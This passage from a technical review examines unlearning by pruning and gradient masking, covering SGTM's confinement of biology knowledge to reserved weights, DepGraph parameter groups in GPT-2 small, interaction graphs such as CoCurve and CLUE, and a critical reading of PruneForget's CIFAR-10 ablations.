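Most of the immediate damage probably occurred because the rest of the model had learned to rely on the deleted neurons. Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM, deals with this directly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every block for the topic they want to remove, and treat three kinds of training text differently. With biology as the topic, the rules are:

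| Training text | Biology weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Used, and learn | Used, but don't learn |
| Labelled as other topics | Set to zero | Used, and learn |
| Unlabelled | Used, and learn | Used, and learn |

The first rule puts biology into the reserved weights, and the second trains the model to handle other topics without them. SGTM also masks the gradients of the weights. The earlier approach masked the gradients passing through the neurons' outputs, which disturbed learning elsewhere in the network and allowed the forget data to change the neurons' outgoing weights.

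Most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology text also goes to the reserved weights, even though such text can change all the weights and so could defeat the method. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved weights have become useful for biology, they reduce the errors on unlabelled biology text, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the topic to remove. After deletion, the model retained only as much knowledge from 144 million words and word pieces of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would gain from about one million.

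### What deleting the reserved weights does

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block for biology and set these to zero after training. They compared this model with two that had never trained on certain articles.

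The table converts each model's loss into training computation. A figure of 38% means an ordinary model would need 38% less training computation to match the model's loss on that kind of text. A negative figure means the model does better than the ordinary one.

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, biology weights deleted | 99% | 38% | 5% |
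| Trained without biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Trained without biology or the related topics | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Deleting fewer than 2% of the feed-forward neurons and about 3% of the attention heads removes nearly all the model's measured knowledge of biology and little of its knowledge of history. The loss is much larger in related subjects. Some of it is unavoidable, since the model that never saw a biology article also does worse on those subjects. The rest probably comes from absorption, because medical articles contain biology that the model learned in the reserved weights and lost when those weights were deleted.

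Despite this success, ordinary training presumably uses far more of the network for biology than SGTM allows, as one of the paper's appendices suggests. Even before the deletion, the SGTM model was much worse at biology than an ordinary model, with a computation figure of 85%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from confining biology to so few weights. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text also change some of the shared weights, the model learned biology much better, and deletion still removed most of it.

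### Six models with different amounts of sharing

Wybitul and colleagues trained the six models described earlier, which separate biology from other topics to different degrees. They never deleted the biology weights from any of these models. The models have the same 254-million-weight design as Shilov and colleagues' model. One had only ordinary training, and the other five had SGTM for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps.

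To check that this worked, they averaged each model's final-layer representations within each article excerpt, so each excerpt became a single point. They then measured the separation between the biology points and the others in three ways. The first is the entanglement score from Zhao and colleagues described earlier. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart the averages of the two sets are after a mathematical transformation. The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other, averaged over many random directions.

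By all three measures, biology moved further from the other topics as the share of SGTM training grew, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues compared related subjects, such as medicine, with the remaining topics. These subjects also separated, but only a quarter to a third as much.

They then applied three unlearning methods, without using any information about which weights SGTM had reserved. WGA and RMU work as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but here both also use retain data. WGA trains on it, and RMU keeps the internal representations of retain examples close to their original values. The third, WDR, trains on the retain set while pushing all the weights away from their starting values. They made the comparison at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

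| Method | Damage to other topics in the least separated model, relative to the most separated | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | Models fall into two clear groups, at up to 40% and at least 60% SGTM |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much | Right order on average, but error margins overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | The 20% model does as well as the most separated ones |

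RMU did very little damage, about a hundredth as much as WDR, so its factor of four is a difference between two small numbers. On medicine and the other related subjects, WGA again did about four times as much damage in the least separated model. WDR showed the same order, but with overlapping margins, and RMU showed no clear order.

This is good evidence that how a model organises its knowledge affects how cleanly it can forget, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout. It is less clear that sharing is the cause. SGTM also concentrates biology in a few weights, so the most separated models differ from the others in location as well as in entanglement, and Wybitul and colleagues concede that they may differ in other ways too. There is also only one model at each level of separation, and the measures cover only the final layer. To show that sharing matters more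 than location, an experiment would have to vary one and hold the other fixed, for example by comparing models that spread biology over many weights used for nothing else with models that confine it to a few.

### What this view predicts for pruning

None of these entanglement experiments tested a pruning method on an ordinary model. If the view is right, pruning away a topic should damage other skills in proportion to how much they share with it. Deleting biology should hurt medicine more than history, as it did with SGTM, and the same pruning method should do more damage to a more entangled model. Pruning Wybitul and colleagues' six models until each had lost the same amount of biology would test this directly.

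The damage should also be hard to avoid using the forget set alone. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) describes this problem in a method that resets weights. Importance scores computed only from the forget data couldn't distinguish weights used just for that data from weights also used for retained knowledge, and changing the highest-scoring weights lowered accuracy on the retain set. The method therefore resets only the weights that matter mainly for the forget data.

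The other prediction is that pruning different sets of weights should produce forgetting equally well. Experiments on editing and localized unlearning are a less reliable guide to this, because those methods can set weights to new values. In the two-neuron sum, changing v₂ to v₂ − d cancels the forget knowledge. Pruning can only change v₂ to zero, which removes whatever v₂ was doing and leaves d in place. Pruning weights that don't store the knowledge can still work if they lie on the route between the knowledge and the output, but there is no reason to expect this of an arbitrary set. The strongest version of the prediction, that any pruning of the same size would work, fits poorly with the finding that selective pruning usually removes programming skill better than random pruning does. A more plausible version is that several reasonable ways of choosing weights would produce about the same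 forgetting for the same damage.

Self-repair complicates even this version. If neurons A and B back each other up, pruning only one of them would not cause forgetting. Forgetting would start only when a mask included both, so two masks of the same size could give very different results.

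## What a pruning dependency graph records and what it leaves out

Self-repair is one reason why anyone who prunes a network to make it forget needs to know which weights depend on which. Software for structured pruning already maps dependencies. The best-known example is DepGraph, which Fang and colleagues released with a library called Torch-Pruning. The map shows which weights must be removed together for the network still to run. It contains nothing the network learned, so it can't show where the network stored the forget set, but it does determine which units a search for that information can sensibly remove.

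### Two rules for drawing the graph

Earlier pruning tools found parameter groups with rules that people worked out by hand for each architecture. DepGraph finds them automatically.

A weight matrix can shrink in two ways. Losing a row gives the layer one fewer output, and losing a column gives it one fewer input. DepGraph therefore represents each layer i by two points, an input side f_i⁻ and an output side f_i⁺. Operations without weights, such as adding two signals, also get two points. Two rules decide which points to join:

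- **Between layers:** if layer j feeds layer i, join f_j⁺ to f_i⁻. Both describe the same list of numbers, so they must have the same length.
- **Within a layer:** join f_i⁻ to f_i⁺ only if deleting entry k on one side means deleting entry k on the other.

The second rule joins the input and output of a nonlinear function, or of a normalisation layer that rescales each number separately. It doesn't join the input and output of a fully connected or convolutional layer, because these layers mix all their inputs, so input k has no special link to output k.

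To find a parameter group, the program starts at any point and follows the edges until it reaches no new points. Deleting entry k at the starting point requires deleting entry k at every point it reached.

In a small network with three inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs, layer A leads to the hidden neurons, r is their nonlinear function, and layer B leads to the outputs. Starting from A⁺, the first rule gives an edge to r⁻, the second gives one from r⁻ to r⁺, and the first gives another from r⁺ to B⁻. The walk stops at B⁻ because each of B's outputs combines all its inputs. These four points form the group, so deleting hidden neuron k removes row k of A (three weights), its bias, and column k of B (two weights). The four hidden neurons account for 24 of the network's 26 parameters, and the other two are the output biases in B.

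A skip connection changes the result. Suppose an earlier layer E produces a signal x, the block computes x + B(r(A(x))), and a later layer C reads the sum. The edges are now:

| Edge | Reason |
|---|---|
| E⁺ – A⁻ | E feeds A |
| E⁺ – sum⁻ | the skip connection |
| A⁺ – r⁻ | A feeds r |
| r⁻ – r⁺ | r acts on each entry separately |
| r⁺ – B⁻ | r feeds B |
| B⁺ – sum⁻ | B feeds the sum |
| sum⁻ – sum⁺ | addition acts on each entry separately |
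| sum⁺ – C⁻ | the sum feeds C |

Starting from A⁺ still gives the small group for one hidden neuron, but starting from E⁺ reaches A⁻, both sides of the sum, B⁺ and C⁻. Deleting entry k of x therefore removes one row each from E and B and one column each from A and C, even though neither A nor B has an edge between its input and output. If C belongs to another block with its own skip connection, the group continues through that block too.

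### Scoring a whole group

The graph lists the groups but doesn't rank them. Fang and colleagues score entry k of a group by adding up the squares of all the weights that would go with it:

I_k = Σ ‖w[k]‖².

The sum can mislead because weights in different layers differ in typical size. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes. But if the incoming and outgoing squared sizes were each 1 before, the score rises from 2 to 100.01.

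Fang and colleagues therefore train the network further before pruning, with an added penalty Σ γ_k I_k. The strength of the penalty depends on how an entry compares with the strongest and weakest in its group:

γ_k = 2^(4(I_max − I_k)/(I_max − I_min)).

For scores of 10, 6 and 2, the values of γ are 1, 4 and 16, so the weakest entries shrink fastest. All of an entry's weights share the same γ, whichever layer they are in. The ℓ1 penalty that Jia and colleagues used for unlearning treats each weight separately, so it may shrink a neuron's incoming weights and leave the outgoing ones large.

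The penalty also helps with the scaling problem. For a ReLU neuron, only the product of the incoming and outgoing weight sizes matters, and for a given product the sum of their squares is smallest when the two are equal. Training under the penalty pushes them towards equality, which makes the sum a better measure of the neuron's strength.

To test whether grouping matters, Fang and colleagues pruned five image networks trained on CIFAR-100. Without grouping, they scored and penalised each convolutional layer separately. With partial grouping, they scored and penalised the convolutional layers in a group together, and with full grouping they included all of the group's weights. The table gives accuracy, in percent, after pruning cut computation to a sixth of the original, using the scores to decide how much to prune from each layer.

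| Network | Unpruned | Random choice | No grouping | Convolutions only | Full grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 72.58 | 60.25 | 63.18 | 62.63 | 65.33 |
| VGG-19 | 73.50 | 69.16 | 50.10 | 69.85 | 70.38 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.73 | 74.52 | 68.57 | 77.22 | 77.78 |
| MobileNetv2 | 70.80 | 62.26 | 37.38 | 66.49 | 68.02 |
| GoogleNet | 77.56 | 74.19 | 63.78 | 74.98 | 75.44 |

Full grouping is best in every row, and scoring layers separately is worse than a random choice in four of the five networks. Most of the gain comes from dividing the pruning sensibly between layers. When every layer was pruned by the same share, full grouping ranged from 1.5 points worse than no grouping to 1.1 points better. Ungrouped scores fail mainly because they remove nearly all the channels from some layers. When VGG-19 was pruned this way to a twelfth of its original computation, its accuracy fell to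 3.87% after some layer was left with only one channel.

Full grouping beats random choice by only 1 to 6 points here. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the networks after pruning, so the surviving weights could relearn much of what the pruned ones had done. The experiment is good evidence that a pruner should evaluate the weights in a group together, but it used no forget set and didn't test for any particular knowledge.

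### Groups in GPT-2 small

Parameter groups in a transformer differ greatly in size. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, is a convenient example. Its main pathway is a list of 768 numbers for each position in the text, and each entry in the list is a channel. Each of the model's 12 layers has 3,072 feed-forward neurons and adds its results to the list through skip connections. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the model can read up to 1,024 positions.

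A feed-forward neuron has 768 incoming weights, one bias and 768 outgoing weights, so deleting it removes 1,537 parameters. Deleting one channel of the main pathway removes far more:

| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token table | one per token | 50,257 |
| Position table | one per position | 1,024 |
| Inputs to queries, keys and values | 12 × 3 × 768 | 27,648 |
| Attention outputs, with bias | 12 × (768 + 1) | 9,228 |
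| Inputs to feed-forward neurons | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Feed-forward outputs, with bias | 12 × (3,072 + 1) | 36,876 |
| Normalisation, a scale and a shift each | 25 × 2 | 50 |
| Total | | 161,947 |

The queries and keys determine which positions attend to which. The token table counts once because GPT-2 uses it both to read tokens and to predict them. The model has 25 normalisation steps, two in each layer and one at the end.

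The 768 channels together have 768 × 161,947 = 124,375,296 parameters. These include everything except the biases of the queries, keys, values and feed-forward neurons, which add 12 × (2,304 + 3,072) = 64,512. The sum is 124,439,808, the model's full parameter count.

One channel therefore has about 105 times as many parameters as one feed-forward neuron, and deleting it affects every layer and every token, so it would be a poor way to remove a single topic. Deleting a channel also removes one incoming and one outgoing weight from each of the model's 36,864 feed-forward neurons, because the groups overlap. For example, the weight from channel 5 to neuron 200 belongs to both the channel's group and the neuron's. Parameter groups are alternative ways to divide the same network, so they can't be separate compartments that each hold different knowledge.

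Larger models have the same pattern. In LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, *LLM-Pruner* (2023) automatically found 11,008 groups in one feed-forward layer, one for each neuron. Each channel group contains a slice of every weight matrix, including the token table.

Comparing such different groups by a summed score would favour the large ones simply because they have more weights. A later method, Isomorphic Pruning, ranks groups only against others with the same structure. *AgenticPruner* (Esmat, Banisharif and Jannesari, 2026), which describes this method, adds a language model that reviews earlier pruning attempts and proposes how much to remove from each kind of group. *PruneNAS* (2026) also sets a separate pruning level for each group, because some groups tolerate pruning better than others. These methods improve on DepGraph's way of choosing what to prune but don't change what the edges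 mean.

### Why training leaves the graph unchanged

Neither of DepGraph's rules depends on weight values or training examples. A network trained on all the data, one retrained without the forget set, and one with random weights therefore have the same graph if they share an architecture. Any calculation that uses only the graph gives the same result for all three, so it can't locate what the first network learned.

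Wang, Rachwan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Structurally Prune Anything* that DepGraph finds a network's connections by tracing the functions that compute its gradients. DepGraph uses the trace only to see which operations follow one another, and ignores the values of the gradients. Their own tool, SPA, reads the operations from a standard file format instead. It marks one channel for deletion and works out which others have to be deleted with it. SPA accepts models "either trained or not", and can prune a network before its first training step.

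Neurons in the same layer are indistinguishable in the graph. SPA needs to trace only one channel per group because the others follow the same pattern. In GPT-2 small, all 3,072 neurons in a feed-forward layer have identical connections in the graph, whether they respond to French, brackets or nothing.

There are two partial exceptions, in which training shapes the architecture. If a pruner uses the forget set to decide how many neurons each layer keeps, the finished network's layer widths could differ from those of a network pruned without it. Comparing the widths might reveal the forget set's influence, but not which of the surviving neurons held it. The other exception is a model like Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers, where training determines which few weights are nonzero, so a graph of those weights would depend on the training data. DepGraph doesn't produce that graph, because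 it treats a whole matrix as one connection even if most of its entries are zero.

Structural coupling does guarantee one kind of functional interaction, between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Suppose a neuron has incoming weight a = 1, outgoing weight b = 1 and no bias, and receives an input of 1. Deleting either weight lowers its output from 1 to 0. Deleting both lowers it by 1 as well, although the separate effects add up to 2. This happens in any network, trained or not, so we can't learn anything about the data from it. Whether two different neurons interact depends on training, and DepGraph's edges don't record that.

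The graph is still useful for unlearning because it prevents a pruner from deleting only some of a unit's weights. If a mask zeroes only a neuron's outgoing weights, the neuron stops affecting the output, but its incoming weights can still detect the forget data. Removing the whole group deletes both the incoming and outgoing weights.

### When a neuron is an arbitrary choice

DepGraph also assumes that the individual entries of a layer are meaningful units to delete. For attention, that assumption is doubtful. Inside a head, no nonlinear function acts on the values between the matrix W_v, which produces them, and the output matrix W_o, which adds the result to the main pathway. Anyone can therefore multiply the values by an invertible matrix R and undo the change in the output matrix:

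(x W_v R)(R⁻¹ W_o) = x W_v W_o.

Any bias on the values changes in the same way. The weights and individual values change, but the head computes exactly the same function. In GPT-2 small, each of the 144 heads has 64 values, so R can be any invertible 64 × 64 matrix.

This freedom can determine whether pruning appears to separate two skills. Suppose a head stores two values, c for code and t for ordinary text, and passes both on unchanged. An equivalent head stores (c + t)/√2 and (c − t)/√2 instead, and its output matrix converts them back. The table shows each head's output, in the order (c, t), after pruning removes its first stored value.

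| Input | Before deletion, both versions | First version after deletion | Second version after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Text | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

The two versions of the head behave identically before pruning and have the same dependency graph. In the first, the deletion removes the code skill and leaves the text skill intact, so the skills look perfectly separable, whereas in the second it damages both equally, so they look entangled.

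Feed-forward neurons don't have this problem, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. For example, two ReLU neurons with inputs 1 and −1 output 1 and 0. Applying the same mixing as above to the inputs gives 0 and √2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Undoing the mixing then gives 1 and −1 instead of the original outputs, 1 and 0. Reordering the neurons preserves the function, but mixing them changes it, so the architecture gives each neuron a definite identity. A neuron still may not represent a meaningful concept, since training can spread one concept over many neurons.

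This difference may partly explain why Pochinkov and Schoots found feed-forward neurons more selective than attention neurons in OPT and RoBERTa. It can't be the only factor, because the two kinds of neuron were about equally selective in Pythia. Pruning whole heads avoids the problem, since R only mixes values within a head, but in their experiments it separated the skills much less well.

The channels of the main pathway are also partly arbitrary. The normalisation steps depend on the average and overall size of the list of channel values, and many rotations preserve both. One can move the scales and shifts of these steps into the matrices that follow, apply such a rotation to the whole pathway, and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's output. Channel 300, for example, would then carry a different mixture of information.

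DepGraph's second rule does not distinguish between these cases. Addition and ReLU both act on each entry separately, so the rule gives each an edge between its input and output. But the main pathway can be rotated through an addition and not through a ReLU, and we need that distinction to judge whether deleting a single entry is a fair test.

### Adding data to the graph

The graph can be evidence about storage only if we also measure how much the model depends on each group for the forget set and for the retain set. Tai and colleagues do something similar by scoring DepGraph's groups with gradients from both datasets. LLM-Pruner also uses data to score its groups. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss, sums the results over the group and takes the absolute value of the total, according to *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026). But LLM-Pruner uses general text and aims to preserve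 the model, so its scores don't single out any topic.

Besides a score for each group, the graph would need measurements of how groups interact, again taken separately for the forget set and the retain set. *Pruning as a Game* (2025) observes that a useful group can become redundant when other groups do overlapping work. In the toy networks described earlier, only the interaction between the two weights showed that deleting both would remove the forget knowledge cleanly.

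*CoCurve* builds a graph of such interactions, though for compressing language models rather than unlearning. Its units are attention heads and blocks of feed-forward neurons. It removes each unit u on its own and records the change δ_u in the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If removing two units simply adds their changes together, the damage from removing both is roughly

½‖δ_u + δ_v‖² = ½‖δ_u‖² + ½‖δ_v‖² + δ_u·δ_v,

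with more weight on tokens the model considers likely. The last term is the edge between the two units. It is positive when the removals push the predictions in the same direction and negative when they partly cancel. For an eight-billion-weight Llama model with 768 units, this takes 768 removals, whereas testing every pair would take 294,528.

These edges predict real damage reasonably well. Among 26 ways of pruning a fifth of the Llama model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured damage was 0.87, though it was only 0.55 among the 12 that did not use random selection. The researchers also found 87 units in the Llama model with low individual scores but strong edges. Forcing the pruner to remove these units lowered average accuracy on 12 tasks to 45.5%, compared with 56.2% when it had to remove units with equally low scores but weak edges.

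However, the shortcut doesn't detect backup units. If either of two units can perform the function alone, δ_u and δ_v are both zero, so CoCurve draws no edge between them and predicts no damage from removing both.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no score based on examining units separately in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. Finding the backup requires removing the main unit first. For two units, they define the interaction as

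δ_uv − δ_u − δ_v,

where δ_uv is the measured change from removing both. For a whole set of removed units, their method measures how much more each remaining unit matters after the set has gone.

The test used GPT-2 small and sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, whom the model has to name. Earlier research had identified three attention heads that supply the right name and eight that act as backups. Removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for the right name, which was originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

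Gong and colleagues' method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model did so 67% of the time. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and their method's figure fell from 94% to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing. In the dependency graph, all 144 heads look alike, each with its own group of 196,800 parameters.

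### A graph built from forget data

CoCurve uses general text, while Gong and colleagues use a task about names, but *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds graphs specifically for unlearning. It finds a small set of connections that reproduces the model's answers on the forget set, and does the same separately for the retain set. It then tests whether each component needs all its inputs (an AND gate) or any one of them (an OR gate, which can represent backups).

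A logic solver searches for a set of components that, if changed, would switch off the forget answers and keep the retain answers. Some components have to change, some have to stay the same, and some would have to do both. Chen and colleagues call the last kind conflict neurons, but many of their units are much larger than single neurons, such as a head's value matrix or an entire feed-forward block.

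The next table shows the results for Zephyr-7B before unlearning, as percentages of the model's units. The forget sets are the cybersecurity and biology questions from WMDP, and each row uses a different retain task.

| Retain task | Cyber: forget only | Cyber: conflict | Biology: forget only | Biology: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 15.7 | 32.3 | 15.6 | 32.3 |
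| Judging the sentiment of a text | 3.7 | 44.2 | 3.9 | 44.1 |
| Judging whether one text implies another | 5.0 | 43.1 | 5.0 | 43.1 |
| Logical operations | 3.9 | 44.1 | 4.0 | 44.1 |

Far more units are in conflict than serve the forget set alone, but this is weaker evidence that knowledge is shared than it first appears, because the method partly builds in that result. When the inputs to a component add up, Chen and colleagues treat them as an OR gate in the forget graph, so all of them have to change, and as an AND gate in the retain graph, so all of them have to stay. Any unit that contributes to both tasks is therefore in conflict, however small its contribution. Large units are more likely to be in conflict, because an entire feed-forward block will almost certainly contribute to both tasks.

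The figures for cybersecurity and biology are also suspiciously similar. They would probably differ more if the graphs captured knowledge of these subjects. Both forget sets consist of multiple-choice questions, so the graphs may mostly describe how the model answers such questions.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the forget-only and conflict units. With sentiment as the retain task, the error rate on the cybersecurity questions rose from 44.5% to 73.3%, close to the 75% expected from guessing among four answers. The rival methods did slightly worse. But average accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 62.4% to 38.8%, so the graph did not lead to a removal that spared other abilities.

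Comparison with a retrained model would better test whether such a graph locates knowledge. Researchers could train two copies of a small model, one with the forget set and one without it, and build a graph for each using the same questions. If the same units were also forget-only in the copy trained without the forget set, the graph would be describing the form of the questions. Only differences between the two graphs that exceed those between repeated training runs could reflect what the forget set added.

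## Whether it matters which weights are pruned

If the influence of the forget set is concentrated in particular weights, using the forget set to choose which weights to prune should erase more of that influence than choosing them without that data. If the influence is spread evenly, only the number of pruned weights should matter. A fair comparison has to prune the same share of every layer and train the remaining weights in the same way, because both can affect forgetting regardless of what the pruned weights stored.

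Research on ordinary accuracy gives no general answer, and the two experiments described here did not involve forgetting. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* chose at random which weights to keep in untrained networks, fixing only the share kept in each layer. These random choices did about as well as existing methods, or better. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports the opposite for a newer search method. That method's masks, which specify the weights to keep, gave better accuracy than scrambled versions of the same masks, especially at high sparsity, so the individual weights did matter.

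### Scoring groups by the forget set

PruneForget, the method of Tai and colleagues for image networks, comes closest to the comparison we need. It gives each parameter group that DepGraph finds a sensitivity score,

S = √( Σ‖forget gradient‖² / (Σ‖retain gradient‖² + ε) ),

where the sums run over all the weights in the group. The forget gradient comes from the unlearning loss described earlier, which measures how far the predictions on the forget set are from uniform. The retain gradient comes from the ordinary loss on the retain set. A high score means that small changes to the group would affect predictions on the forget set much more than they would affect the loss on the retain set.

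The method then rescales the score to S′ = 1 + S/(median score) and divides the group's usual importance by S′. If the median score is 1, a group with importance 8 and score 3 ends up with 8/4 = 2, while a group with importance 5 and score 1 ends up with 5/2 = 2.5. PruneForget therefore removes the first group before the second, even though the first has larger weights.

For the image classifier ResNet-18, the procedure has three stages:

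1. **Shrinking.** The network trains for 100 passes under DepGraph's group penalty, multiplied by S′, so groups with high scores shrink faster. Most steps train on the retain set, and an occasional step of gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set.
2. **Pruning.** The groups with the lowest adjusted importance go, until every layer has lost the same share of its channels.
3. **Recovery.** The smaller network trains for another 100 passes, again with occasional ascent steps. The score plays no part here.

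The benchmark for success is a model retrained without the forget set and then pruned by the same pipeline. Removing half the channels of ResNet-18 cuts it from 11.2 million weights to 2.8 million, so a comparison with an unpruned retrained model would mix the effects of forgetting with those of pruning.

### What happens when the score changes

Tai and colleagues tested several versions of the score on CIFAR-10, with a random half of the training images as the forget set. The average gap is the mean difference from the standard in forget error, retain accuracy and test accuracy. The advantage is test error minus forget error, which checks for leftover information, as in the earlier results on sparsity. Divergence measures how much the network's predicted probabilities differ from the standard's. All columns except the last are percentages or percentage points.

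| Score | Forget error | Test accuracy | Average gap | Advantage on forget images | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (retrained, then pruned) | 7.60 | 92.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Same for every group | 6.11 | 92.91 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Random | 5.31 | 93.19 | 1.09 | 1.50 | 0.23 |
| Retain gradient only | 8.64 | 91.11 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Forget gradient only | 7.44 | 92.25 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
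| Both | 7.44 | 92.22 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The forget data matters a great deal, judged by the average gap. The forget gradient alone brings the gap down to 0.07, and adding the retain gradient hardly changes it. Every network in the table has the same layer widths, so the number of channels each layer keeps can't explain this result, although it might explain the difference between iterative and one-shot masks. The figures are averages over ten trials, and the differences in forget error are too large to be chance.

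The retain-only score weakens this conclusion. Tai and colleagues say that it impairs forgetting, but the network pruned with it misclassifies more of the forget images than the standard does. Its gap is large because it is about a point less accurate on both forget and test images. Its advantage on the forget images is 0.25 points, close to the standard's 0.20. Pruning with a score calculated without any forget images therefore left no more sign of them than the full method did, though the loss of accuracy may have contributed.

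The choice of forget set is a bigger problem. It is a random sample of 25,000 images, half of the training data, and the original network learned both halves in the same way. The average gradient over the forgotten half should therefore be nearly the same as over the retained half. It contains very little information about which half to forget, so it can't direct the pruner to weights that mattered especially for that half.

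The groups selected by the score may still hold memorised details of training images in general. If so, pruning them would remove details of both the retained and the forget images, and training on the retain set would then restore only those of the retained images. This would be evidence that memorised details are stored in particular groups, but not that the forget set's details are stored separately from those of other training images.

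A simple way to separate these explanations would be to calculate the forget gradient from the forget images, from an equal number of retained images, and from images the network has never seen, leaving everything else unchanged. The unlearning loss doesn't use labels, so the same calculation works for all three. If retained images worked as well as forget images, the score would not be locating the forget set. If unseen images also worked as well, it would not be locating memorised details either. Tai and colleagues don't report this test.

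### Tuning and timing

PruneForget also depends on how often it takes an ascent step on the forget set. Tai and colleagues chose this frequency by comparing the results with the standard, using the same average gap that they report. With half the data to forget, the search went as follows:

| Retain steps per forget step | Forget error | Test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.03 | 91.54 | 0.70 |
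| 50 | 8.17 | 92.00 | 0.26 |
| 80 (chosen) | 7.44 | 92.22 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 7.41 | 92.24 | 0.07 |

Choosing the wrong frequency of ascent steps hurts the result about as much as replacing the score with a constant. Tai and colleagues report no separate search for the best frequency with uniform or random scores. With a uniform score, the forget error was 1.5 points too low. More frequent ascent steps raised the full method's forget error by up to 1.6 points, so a separate search might have closed much of the gap. The search also requires a retrained model for comparison, which approximate unlearning is meant to make unnecessary.

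Another ablation started with a pipeline that ignored the forget set in all three stages, which gave a gap of 0.78. Using the forget set in the first stage lowered the gap to 0.41, using it in the first two lowered it to 0.34, and using it in all three lowered it to 0.06. The second stage, in which the score directly affects which groups are chosen, therefore contributed only 0.07. This understates the score's influence, because the first stage has already shrunk the groups with high scores.

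The third stage reduced the advantage on the forget images the most, from 0.77 points to 0.34, although it doesn't use the score. But the uniform-score version apparently included the same third stage and still had an advantage of 0.98. Perhaps the ascent steps work better on a network already changed using the score, or perhaps they are too infrequent for the uniform-score network.

Updating the score during the first stage gave a worse gap, 0.30 compared with 0.06. This is weak evidence against interactions between groups. Rescoring should help if removing one group changes the importance of others, but these updates came before any group was removed, and each used only 20 batches of data.

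Dividing the shrinking and pruning into ten rounds also gave a gap of about 0.3, but the advantage on the forget images fell to 0.16 points, slightly below the standard's 0.20. The gap was large mainly because the network was more accurate than the standard on both the forget and the test images. A network can have a small average gap only if it matches the standard's overall accuracy, which depends on much more than what it remembers.

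The divergence column doesn't support targeted pruning. PruneForget's predictions are slightly further from the standard's than those of the networks with uniform or random scores. We don't know what a good value would be, because Tai and colleagues don't report the divergence between two standards from separate training runs. If that divergence were also about 0.23, the measure would mostly reflect the randomness of training.

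### Forgetting without choosing by the forget set

The ordinary pruning pipeline, which has no unlearning loss and no sensitivity score, had almost the same average gap as PruneForget. When the forget set was a whole category of CIFAR-10, the ordinary pipeline reached the correct forget error of 100%, with an average gap of 0.15, compared with 0.14 for PruneForget. With five categories to forget, both had a gap of 0.07.

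The reason is probably the data used for fine-tuning. The baseline almost certainly trained on the retain set alone, for 200 passes. This amounts to unlearning by fine-tuning, with 20 times as many passes as in the original experiments on sparsity. The appendix doesn't list the images used, but the running times scale with the size of the retain set. The pipeline took 984 seconds when a random tenth of the data was to be forgotten and 556 seconds when half was, a ratio of 0.57, while the ratio between the sizes of the two retain sets is 0.56. A network still training on the labelled images of a category would also be unlikely to get all of them wrong.

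Random forgetting is harder, and here the amount of pruning makes a large difference. The table shows the advantage on forget images, in percentage points, when the model has to forget half the data.

| Channels removed | Weights left | Standard | Ordinary pipeline | PruneForget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 9% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

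As pruning removes more channels, the ordinary pipeline retains less trace of the forget images, even though it doesn't target them. At 70% pruning it does as well as PruneForget, and its average gap is even smaller (0.08 against 0.44), although PruneForget did better at this level when only a tenth of the data was to be forgotten (0.01 against 0.31). These results suggest that the number of remaining weights matters, at least when few remain. Targeting seems to help most when pruning is light, but PruneForget also takes ascent steps that the ordinary pipeline lacks, so we can't attribute the benefit to the choice of groups alone.

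The benefit was smaller for Swin, a transformer, on the TinyImageNet image dataset. With a fifth of the channels removed and a tenth of the data forgotten, the gap was 0.59 for the ordinary pipeline and 0.54 for PruneForget. With half the data forgotten, the gap was 0.88 for the ordinary pipeline and 0.43 for PruneForget.

I should not rely on the divergence figures for the other pruning levels, because the 30% and 70% figures are identical in every row and also match those for CIFAR-100. This looks like a copying error.

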